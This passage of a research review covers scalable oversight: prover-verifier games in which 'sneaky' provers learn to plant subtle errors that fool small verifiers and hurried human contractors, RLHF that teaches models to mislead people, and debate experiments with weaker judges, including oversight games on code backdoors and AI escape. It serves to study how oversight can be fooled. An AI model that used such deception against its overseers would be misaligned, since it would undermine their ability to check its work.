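Readers have since had similar trouble with the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was also rewarded for matching an answer key. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), participants gave R1's raw reasoning a median comprehensibility rating of 3.46. Summaries of that reasoning, explanations of it and step-by-step reasoning generated by an algorithm all scored between 4.27 and 4.56. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), which seems to describe the same study, also reports that R1's reasoning took readers more mental effort to follow. These ratings do not measure how many errors the readers would have caught.

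### How small the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the capability gap by the compute used to pretrain each model. In their main run, the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute. They then varied the verifier while keeping the prover the same. They also varied the verifier's size under iterative goodharting, the variant that rewards only convincingness.

| Verifier's compute as a share of the prover's | Training with helpful and sneaky roles | Iterative goodharting |
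|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable; weak prover, poor legibility | Smaller benefit |
| 1/1,000 | Stable | Smaller benefit |
| About 1/300 to 1/100 | Stable | Largest benefit |
| About 1/63 | Stable | Not reported |
| Equal | Verifier gains no robustness; accurate prover, poor legibility | Smaller benefit |

With the smallest verifier, the prover's writing degenerated. Its solution to the problem about Shawna's father begins with repeated statements that it will define some useful concepts and ends with the answer "385 dollars". The verifier evidently gave high scores to this kind of text.

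Kirchner and colleagues suggest a different reason for the failure at each end of the range. A verifier that is too limited may be unable to check the solutions, whatever the prover writes. If the verifier closely resembles the prover, the sneaky prover can more easily simulate the verifier's mistakes and so keeps finding new ways to fool it.

The second explanation accounts for the lack of robustness better than it accounts for the poor legibility. It may also matter that a verifier as large as the prover can solve many of the problems itself. It could then score a solution by its final answer, and the prover would have little reason to make the steps clear. The experiment did not test this.

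The researchers warn that poor settings might also explain both failures. They tuned the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data for only one size, 1/1,000, and used the same mix for the others. The goodharting runs are some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers tuned the mix at 1/1,000 there too, yet verifiers three to ten times larger benefited more.

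Because the prover stayed the same throughout, the sweep cannot separate the effect of the ratio between the models from that of the verifier's absolute ability. If the smallest verifier failed because it could not follow arithmetic, harder problems would require a larger verifier, even with the same prover. The ratio would matter if the largest verifier failed because it was too similar to the prover. A developer who wants to check a much stronger model on much harder work therefore cannot assume that a verifier with a thousandth of that model's compute is the right size.

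The sweep also provides little evidence about which verifier size produces the best solutions for people. The main human study used only the run with the 1/1,000 verifier. People judged solutions from the equal-sized verifier's run in a smaller pilot with design problems, and the run with the smallest verifier has only samples and accuracy curves.

### How long the verifiers withstood attack

Within each round of training, both prover roles became steadily more convincing to the verifier. From one round to the next, the sneaky prover needed more steps to find wrong solutions that scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. This increase may have been a side effect of having one model play both roles. To test that, Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers that were only sneaky against verifiers from five rounds, using each of the three rewards.

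Larger verifiers resisted attacks for longer. Against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after round 0. A verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4. The correctness-gated attack is a useful test of whether the robustness generalises, because the verifiers had never trained on solutions written for that attack's reward.

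These figures measure how much computing power an attack takes. A verifier that withstands 8,000 steps might fail after 20,000, or against a different method, and Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete. The increase from round to round is better evidence than any single figure because it means an attacker needs more computing power each time.

They also tested the verifiers by best-of-n selection, in which the verifier scores n solutions to a problem and the researchers check whether the highest-scoring one is correct. The test gets harder as n grows. A verifier that ranks most pairs of solutions correctly can still fail if it gives one wrong solution far too high a score. To keep the prover's accuracy from affecting the result, the researchers used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, drawn from as many as 2,560 samples per problem, so a verifier that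 chose at random would be right half the time.

Best-of-n accuracy rose over the rounds, but each verifier judged solutions from the helpful prover of its own round. The later verifiers may have been better judges, or the later solutions may have been easier to judge. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who will use the two models together, but it matters to anyone who wants to use the verifier on another model's work.

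### What human readers could judge

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds of training. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's human-like solutions, even though the prover solved many more problems. Prover-verifier training thus avoided the loss of legibility that came with correctness-only training.

Since half of the solutions were wrong, the improvement cannot come from contractors simply trusting the prover more. However, the wrong solutions in this part of the study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, which it had not been trained to disguise. The researchers also excluded any problem for which 128 samples were all correct or all wrong, about a third of the total in each round, so the results cover problems of moderate difficulty for the prover.

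The sneaky prover's errors became harder to find. In an early round, it calculated that Shawna is 9 and then multiplied 9 by 5 to get 36. Two rounds later, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3 but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly, giving the father's age as 75. In another late solution, it divided 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. Every later step follows from that mistake, so the number of gallons to buy came out as four instead of three.

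GPT-4's ratings of short portions of these solutions show the same change. In later rounds, the average portion of a sneaky solution scored higher, but the worst portion still scored very low. So GPT-4 could still find the flaw, which had become an isolated error in otherwise sound work.

Human contractors labelled a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share also fell from round to round. This result comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Only ten contractors took part, and they had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Practice would have made them better at the later rounds and hidden part of the decline, but fatigue could have caused the decline by itself.

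If the decline is real, training against a small verifier helps people judge a prover that is trying to be right, but it also produces another prover that is better at fooling them. The contractors had no chance to learn from each new kind of deception, as the verifier does through retraining. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the sneaky prover to write flawed work for critic models to practise on. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that training powerful systems to mislead a weaker verifier could also lead to the manipulation of people.

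The answer key distinguishes the helpful prover from a merely persuasive one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback on reading questions and programming made people more likely to approve of wrong answers. Iterative goodharting is similar, and in the same flawed pilot its solutions did not significantly improve human accuracy over three rounds.

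### From hurried contractors to superhuman work

Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that legibility to a small model carried over to people, and they hope it will help people evaluate systems more capable than themselves. The verifier was judging a model much stronger than itself, but the contractors were only short of time. With a pencil and a few minutes, most adults could probably solve grade-school problems, many of which the prover got wrong.

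Readers who are short of time benefit from clear layout, short steps and an obvious order. Readers who lack the ability to solve the problem need steps they can check without being able to produce the whole solution, and a clearer layout won't help if they can't check a crucial step. Because the contractors could have done every step themselves, the study mostly measures the first kind of help.

The transfer may have happened because a small language model and a hurried reader overlook the same errors, such as a wrong multiplier in a fluent paragraph. This is plausible for elementary arithmetic, and it fits the fall in human accuracy on sneaky solutions. The experiment does not show that a small model and a human expert would overlook the same errors in a new proof or a research plan.

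Roytburg and colleagues provide some evidence on harder subjects. They also had small models judge the stronger models' reasoning, but without a training game or human readers. On competition maths, the small judges were better at spotting wrong reasoning from the models whose unfinished reasoning had helped weak models most. On law-school logic puzzles, helpful reasoning led to fewer false alarms but did not help the judges find more errors. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

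Roytburg and colleagues attribute the difference to the knowledge each subject requires. A reader can redo a line of algebra, but cannot tell from a written solution alone whether its claim about a chemical reaction is true. Grade-school maths is among the easiest subjects to check, since the problem contains almost everything a checker needs.

Their competition-maths results also suggest that artificial errors can make a judge look better than it is. A 3.8-billion-parameter judge had an F1 score of 0.83 at finding errors that another model had planted in GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. It scored 0.47 on errors GPT-OSS-120B had made naturally, and 0.63 on those made by the less accurate GPT-OSS-20B. Part of the drop may be due to harder problems, because the natural errors came from questions that most of the models had failed.

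In the same study, longer reasoning tended to help the weak models more, with a correlation of 0.68, but it is unlikely to help a contractor who has only 45 seconds. A verifier could therefore reward thoroughness that a person has no time to read. To test this, a human study on harder problems would need to vary the time limit.

### The legibility tax and a separate translator

The helpful prover was less accurate than the prover trained only for correct answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". According to OpenAI, prover-verifier training improved accuracy half as much as correctness-only training did. Kim and Lee put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the correctness-only prover's at about 80%.

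Kirchner and colleagues think this may overstate how much accuracy a model must lose to write readable solutions. Their prover used the same text to work out the answer and justify it to the verifier. A model may need false starts and shorthand to solve a problem, and a reward for readable text discourages both. They proposed letting one model solve the problem freely and training another to turn its working into a justification. This would also avoid rewarding the solver for making its reasoning readable, which they fear could teach a model to hide its intentions.

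Kim and Lee's solver and translator follow this plan, with the solver fixed before the translator trains. The solver and translator both started from Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B. The models' accuracy on 1,024 test problems was as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correct answers | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
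| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator's reward required it to keep the solver's answer, which it did 99.8% of the time, so it unsurprisingly kept the solver's accuracy too. This shows that a translator can learn to leave the answer unchanged while training against a verifier, which removes the tax as measured by accuracy.

It is less certain whether the translated solutions are easier to judge. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier was becoming more robust. Kim and Lee also observed that the faithful translations became shorter and more structured. They ran no human study and stopped after two rounds. A preliminary experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier produced little visible improvement in legibility.

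The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training probably exaggerates the tax. In Kim and Lee's version, that training kept only about 27% of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half in the original experiment. They suggest that the ordinary prover may also have lost accuracy because it had no room to reason before writing its proof. A private scratchpad might have recovered some of that accuracy without a separate translator. The gap between the models was also different. The verifier had about a fifth of the translator's parameters but came from a newer model family, so it may not have been much weaker.

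When the solver is wrong, a faithful translator has to present a wrong answer, but making it convincing would defeat the purpose. Kim and Lee's reward turns negative for convincing translations of wrong answers, but unconvincing ones receive a fixed penalty of −2. With four translations per problem, the normalised verifier score cannot exceed about 1.7, so the translator always loses less for a convincing translation than for an unconvincing one. The verifier therefore still has to catch the solver's mistakes, with only limited help from the translator.

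### Verifiers that can ask questions

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human experiment on code or harder maths. The closest work on code is the earlier study by Hammond and Adam-Day, who changed the game so that the verifier can question the prover over several turns before it decides. They tested this on a toy problem with small networks and on real programs with language models, without human readers in either test.

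The toy problem was to decide whether two graphs (networks of connected points) are the same apart from the labels on their points. A verifier can learn to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover can supply a good match, the graphs are probably the same. Verifiers can't use this test in the original one-message game, and in that game they gained nothing from the prover.

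Hammond and Adam-Day varied the width and depth of the verifier's network and compared a trained prover with one that sent random messages. The trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could learn to use the prover's answers. The largest verifiers needed little help, and the smallest failed even with it. This resembles the pattern in Kirchner and colleagues' sweep, but the reason is partly different because the large verifiers here succeeded on their own.

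The test on code used 4,877 programming problems with human-written solutions. GPT-4o-mini inserted a subtle bug into a copy of each solution, typically by changing about seven characters. The verifier, also GPT-4o-mini, had to accept or reject a program after questioning the prover, GPT-4o, which argued for acceptance whether or not the program worked. Before any training, the verifier was already more accurate with the prover than without it at every difficulty level. After eight rounds of training, verifiers in the question-and-answer games were around 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone.

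Some of that gain reflects a weak baseline. The training method kept only the cases that the verifier had predicted correctly. The lone verifier already tended to reject programs, and this training led it to reject even more. When the researchers replaced some of its predictions with the true labels during training, its average accuracy rose considerably.

Training on true labels also reduced a stricter measure of error in every game, the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. These programs matter because running the same verifier again will not expose the error. The improvement was especially large for debate, where the prover arguing for rejection has the easier task because it needs to point to only one bug, while its opponent has to defend every line.

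## Debates in which the judge lacks information

Debate has usually helped judges who lack information that the debaters have. It is less clear what this implies for judges who have all the material but cannot follow the reasoning.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The judge in the 2018 digit experiment was a small image classifier. Irving and colleagues trained it on randomly chosen pixels of the pen stroke and then froze it. One debater argued for the true digit, and the other argued for a false digit that it had to name at the start. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six. The judge then chose whichever of the two digits it scored higher.

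The debaters were search programs, not trained models. Before each move, a debater simulated 10,000 ways the game could continue and used the judge to score the outcomes, so the liar could search directly for ways to fool the judge. The researchers tried all nine possible lies for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them worked. The honest debater still won on 88.9% of the images, while the judge alone classified 59.4% correctly from random pixels. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%.

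Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one digit. In a second version, the liar won if the judge picked any wrong digit, so it could change which digit it argued for during the game. The honest debater then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This version is more comparable to the test with random pixels, because the judge again chooses among all ten digits. With six pixels, the gain over random pixels was 15 points, about half the 29.5 points in the first version.

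Debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. Suppose the digit is a 5 and the liar calls it a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which the two digits share. The honest debater reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the liar cannot remove them. Irving and colleagues reasoned that an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the truth than for a lie.

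Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels with ink. To prove that a 5 is not an 8, the honest debater would need to reveal an empty spot where an 8 has ink.

Irving and colleagues also tested debate with people, using a photograph of a cat or a dog that the debaters can see and the judge can't. The debaters may say anything about the photograph, but each can reveal only one pixel. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. They go on until they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which Alice reveals. One pixel can be enough to check a long argument, because a debater who could expose a lie and doesn't is in effect admitting that the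 claim is true. The honest side usually won, but these were informal games. The method also requires evidence that the judge can be shown. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, which can't be usefully debated if the judge never sees the coin.

### Arguments for readers in a hurry

The experiments with language mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired professional writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and to attach one to three extracts from the passage. Crowd workers then had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could see the whole passage but did not have time to read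 it.

Extracts helped these judges, but adding arguments did not. On questions whose wrong option met both of the researchers' tests for a good distractor, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and extracts, and 71.7% with the story, extracts and arguments. In a follow-up survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

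One possible reason was that neither writer had answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, and gave a more carefully selected group of judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The judges chose correctly 74.8% of the time with extracts alone, 72.8% with arguments added, and 72.2% with counter-arguments added as well. None of the differences was statistically significant. Poor writing is not an obvious explanation, because two reviewers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

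### Hiding the story altogether

Debate first helped on QuALITY when the judge could not see the story at all. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people as both debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates on New York University's debate team. Debaters could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story, which the software highlighted as genuine. Judges could ask questions and stop whenever they liked. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who was 90% sure of the right answer scored −0.15 before the penalty, and one who was undecided scored −1. This scoring rule encouraged judges to report their real confidence and to stop once another round seemed unlikely to help.

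The judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). They could seldom guess the answer beforehand, and in 91% of debates the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Accuracy with debate was therefore about 34 points higher than with guessing but only 10 points higher than with consultancy, even though the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

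Debate judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average, and slightly less newly quoted text per round than consultancy judges. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it. This is some of the better evidence that an opponent does more than add text. But an opponent may also quote more useful passages. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, a dishonest consultant had withheld key evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

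When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 lied less convincingly than people did. Judges were right in 87% of its dishonest consultancies but only 60% of those by people, which made consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations.

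### Model debaters and trained judges

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training the debater and the judge together. Two copies of a fine-tuned Claude 2 each wrote one argument without seeing the other's. Reinforcement learning rewarded the debater for arguments the judge preferred, while the judge learned from the correct answers. On 500 held-out questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A "blind" judge that had the same training but saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so many of the questions were evidently guessable without the story. The judge's lead over the blind judge grew from about 6 points to about 11. Stronger debaters made no clear difference to accuracy, which suggests that most of the improvement came from training the judge.

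In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) made the debaters more persuasive and left the judges untrained in their main experiments. For each turn, a debater wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and a second model chose the one most likely to persuade a judge, without needing an answer key. Debates had three rounds. A consultant could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges read about as much in consultancy as in debate.

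| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | 89% or more |

The last human figure is an estimate from an earlier study of people who read the stories without a time limit.

Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Greater persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer than for the wrong one. With consultants, the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. The debate result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to train models to win debates, since the debaters that were better at winning also informed the judge better. However, picking the best of 16 attempts optimizes for persuasiveness only mildly compared with a long training run, and the debaters were ordinary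 assistant models that had already learned to be fairly honest.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the debaters themselves. Their debater, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, wrote two versions of each speech, played out the rest of the debate from both, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was a GPT-4-Turbo model fine-tuned on verdicts from the two earlier studies with human judges. After training, the debater won 67% of its matches against other versions of itself, up from 31%, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants did not improve the judge's accuracy. The debaters also learned to quote nearly twice as many words from the story, while the consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves.

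Arnesen and colleagues then separated the advantage of debate into parts by improving the consultancy baseline in steps:

| Procedure | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, for a right or wrong answer | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| Debate, in which each side can reply | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore arose without either side seeing the other's arguments. One-round debates, which allow no reply, were also as accurate as two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions, although Irving and colleagues had expected debate to work because of refutation. The other two points may also be partly due to training, because the debaters had learned to argue against an opponent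 and the consultants had not.

### What a verified quotation proves

In the model debates, a program compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The judge was told to trust only those. A debater can select a verified quotation but cannot alter it, as with a pixel in the digit game. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot, and a judge who had never seen the story could not tell.

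The model judge was least accurate when it read only the debaters' arguments, more accurate with arguments and quotations, and most accurate with quotations alone. On balance, the arguments helped the wrong side. In a survey, 81% of human judges said they relied mostly on the quotations, and in 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. The check on quotations also depends on the judge following instructions, and some model judges gave weight to unverified quotations anyway.

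A verified quotation proves only that the words are in the story. In one example from Parrish and colleagues, the question is what an alien ship is most concerned about. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. Both writers quoted the same line, in which the ship pleads that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The second answer is wrong because the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can show that. The honest debater in the digit game had the same difficulty showing that a spot was empty.

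Khan and colleagues judged that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the mistaken debates, and that it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text in 14%.

### From missing text to missing skill

The hidden-story experiments tested judges who could not see the text, and they give little support for the idea that debate would also help a judge who cannot follow the reasoning. When Khan and colleagues gave the story to their model judge, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly by itself. It had the skill to do the task and lacked only the text, and debate partly substituted for reading it. Their strongest judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was also the model behind their best debaters. In the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, the judge was probably much more capable than the 8-billion-parameter debaters it judged.

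Debate helped less when Khan and colleagues used less capable judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate in debates longer than two rounds, apparently because it could not keep track of the longer argument. More rounds should have helped if debate benefits weak reasoners in the same way it benefits uninformed readers.

The two null results from Parrish and colleagues are more direct evidence, because their judges could open the story. But unlike in the later experiments, the arguments were fixed texts, the judges could not ask questions, and there was at most one round of replies. Any of these differences could explain why debate failed. The first of the two studies includes a cleaner comparison, between two groups that differed only in whether they also saw the arguments. Finding the right extract helped hurried readers, but adding an argument about it did not.

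Kenton and colleagues (2024) varied the information gap within a single study and found that debate had little benefit over answering directly when no information was hidden from the judge. Elasky and colleagues interpret the earlier results on QuALITY as a sign that some of the gains come from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) likewise suggests that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to give up an existing belief.

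Debate may still help a weak reasoner, but the evidence has to come from experiments in which the judge sees everything. Yet researchers have continued to hide the story from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) argues that this makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill, because the judge must decide on the quality of the arguments alone. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that a judge did best with quotations and no arguments.

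### Whether real overseers will lack information too

A better defence is that real overseers will also lack information, since nobody can read a whole codebase or several thousand papers to check one answer. Irving and colleagues had such cases in mind when they proposed that debaters reveal small parts of a question too large for a person to take in, such as one about a 10-gigapixel image of the sky. Michael and colleagues find it promising that their judges needed so little of the story, since the same approach might work for bodies of knowledge that no judge could learn. There was also a practical reason for the design. Radhakrishnan thought differences in capability would probably be more relevant in the end, but that experiments with hidden information were more likely to work with the models of 2023 and might show similar dynamics.

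The defence holds where both sides accept a record and dispute only what it contains, as when an overseer asks whether an agent's log shows that it deleted a file. It is weaker where the record itself may be wrong. A verified quotation from a scientific paper shows only that the paper contains the sentence, which may still be false. The defence fails where there is no record. Khan and colleagues note that a model may know things from training that it cannot easily cite, and that debates about mathematics or physics may need simulators or experimental data in place of quotations.

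The amount of text is also a problem. Michael and colleagues found that the honest side missed the best evidence in 46% of the human debates that judges got wrong, even though the stories were only about 7,000 tokens (word fragments) long. The right passage would be harder to find in a million pages, and it would be harder still to show that no such passage exists.

An overseer may have the right page and still not understand it. Michael and colleagues therefore describe the gap in their experiments as a limited notion of an expertise gap, and Arnesen and colleagues doubt that hidden text is the best proxy for differences in reasoning ability. This limitation matters especially for small trained judges, because a developer can often close their information gap easily by adding the documents to the judge's input.

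## Debates in which the judge sees everything but is less capable

When the judge can read the whole problem, the debaters have no hidden text to supply, so any benefit has to come from what they can work out and explain. Reviewing earlier work in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako wrote that debate's advantage disappears under these conditions, but later experiments have given more mixed results. These studies mostly use existing models without further training, so they measure the judge's accuracy before any model has been optimised against its verdicts.

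A wider capability gap can lower a judge's accuracy after a debate while raising its uplift, the improvement over its accuracy alone. For example, one judge might be right 70% of the time alone and 75% after a debate, while a weaker judge is right 50% of the time alone and 65% after a debate. The weaker judge is less accurate but gains 15 percentage points instead of 5. Either difference might mostly reflect the judge's own skill rather than the gap between judge and debaters. Separating the two would require some runs that keep the same judge while the debaters get stronger. Most studies instead keep the debaters fixed and vary the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 argues before every judge.

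### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison. They turned nine sets of questions into two-choice form, took 128 questions from each, and made about 5 million model calls. Three sets relied on an article hidden from the judge. Five had no hidden material and covered school mathematics, artificial logic puzzles, common misconceptions, college subjects and graduate-level science. The ninth used images, which only one judge could read. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants in the main experiments. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

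Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On the five text tasks with nothing hidden, the comparison with answering alone was less favourable:

| Judge | Accuracy after debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Lower |

Kenton and colleagues think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini 1.5 Pro was no less capable than the debaters. That leaves the two middle judges as the informative cases, and they showed little or no benefit from debate. The p-value for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because it comes from one of four such comparisons.

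The judges' accuracy roughly followed their general ability. Gemma 7B was the least accurate, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro were about equal, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most accurate. Accuracy therefore fell as the gap between judge and debaters widened, but the judges' improvement over answering alone did not steadily rise or fall.

The judges may have been better prepared for answering questions than for judging debates, because developers tune their models on questions and answers. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict either made no difference or reduced accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning made it disregard better reasoning from the debaters. Cutting the debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect.

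In open consultancy, the consultant picks which answer to argue for. It picked the right answer on 84% of the questions in the five text tasks, and the judge was about as likely to be convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, one debater picks its answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges caught many more of the wrong choices in open debate but also rejected more of the right ones. Because right choices were about five times as common as wrong ones, the extra rejections could cancel the benefit of catching more wrong choices. On these tasks the strongest judge was about as accurate with open debate as with open consultancy, and the weaker judges were less accurate with open debate.

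In the same study, the researchers also varied the debaters and gave each one an Elo rating, a measure of strength calculated from wins and losses, as in chess. On tasks with a hidden article, debaters with higher ratings led to more accurate verdicts. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy both varied less, perhaps because a judge who can see everything depends less on what the debaters write. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (2024) also reports that the link Khan and colleagues found between persuasive debaters and accurate judges, using hidden stories, did not hold when the judge was weaker at reasoning rather than missing information.

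### Ratings for judges and debaters

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, extended the idea of ratings to the judge. They treat oversight as a game that the judge wins by choosing the right answer. If the judge's rating in this game is E_J and the debaters' is E_D, the judge wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_D − E_J)/400))

Equal ratings give the judge a 50% chance. A judge rated 400 points lower wins one time in eleven.

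The next step relates a model's rating in the game to its general ability, g. As a stand-in for general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. Their curve has two plateaus joined by a straight line:

- E = E₁ when g is at or below a lower threshold g₁;
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂;
- E = E₂ when g is at or above an upper threshold g₂.

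On the lower plateau, a player lacks the minimum ability for the game, as a toddler does at chess. On the upper plateau, more ability no longer helps. Two perfect players at noughts and crosses, for example, always draw. A simple counting game produced roughly this shape. For the oversight games, Engels and colleagues used a statistical criterion to decide whether to fit the data with plateaus or only a straight line.

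One experiment ran debates with 13 models. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions with no article to hide from the judge, judges' ratings rose with their general ability, while debaters' ratings stayed flat. A more capable model argues better for both right and wrong answers, so the two effects can cancel. Logic puzzles gave a similar result, but on one of the reading tasks both judges' and debaters' ratings were nearly flat. If debaters' ratings don't rise with ability, a judge's accuracy in a single debate depends on its own ability, and stronger debaters would not reduce it. The evidence is thin, though, because each dataset supplied only 20 questions, so the measured accuracy of a judge that is right 70% of the time would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

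The study's best-known result for debate is a success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 points in general rating. The researchers calculated this rate for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so they multiplied each step's probability of success and chose the number of steps that gave the highest product. Three other games had much lower rates: 13.5% for the social deduction game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape attempt.

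Debate's lead over the other games is weak evidence of its merits, because a judge that picks a side at random wins half of its debates, while random play almost never wins the other games. The judge's 51.7% is barely better than chance. The calculation also assumes that every model lies exactly on the fitted lines and that the lines continue without reaching a plateau. The researchers never observed a 400-point gap, since the general ratings of the models in the debates ranged from 1103 to 1377, a difference of 274 points.

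### Five pairings with a critic

Elasky and colleagues ran debates in which two copies of a model stronger than the judge played proposer and critic. The critic could agree with the solution, so neither copy had to defend an answer it considered wrong. The tasks were nearly 1,000 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

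The judge ruled on the same kind of solution under four conditions. It saw the solution alone, the solution with its author's defence (consultancy), the solution with the critic's opening review, or a full debate with rebuttals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum summary of the work, give these macro-F1 scores:

| Debater / judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
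|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | Grids | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | Grids | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

The first three judges scored 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points (hundredths of macro-F1) higher with full debate than with consultancy. The last two judges' scores changed by 1.4 and −0.2 points, which is within sampling error, although a gain of three to five points could have gone undetected.

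Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer wrong solutions. The published counts allow a comparison between the judge's false positive rate and the critic's own:

| Debater / judge | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | about 61% | 33% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | about 49% | 22% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | about 70% | 47% | 51% |

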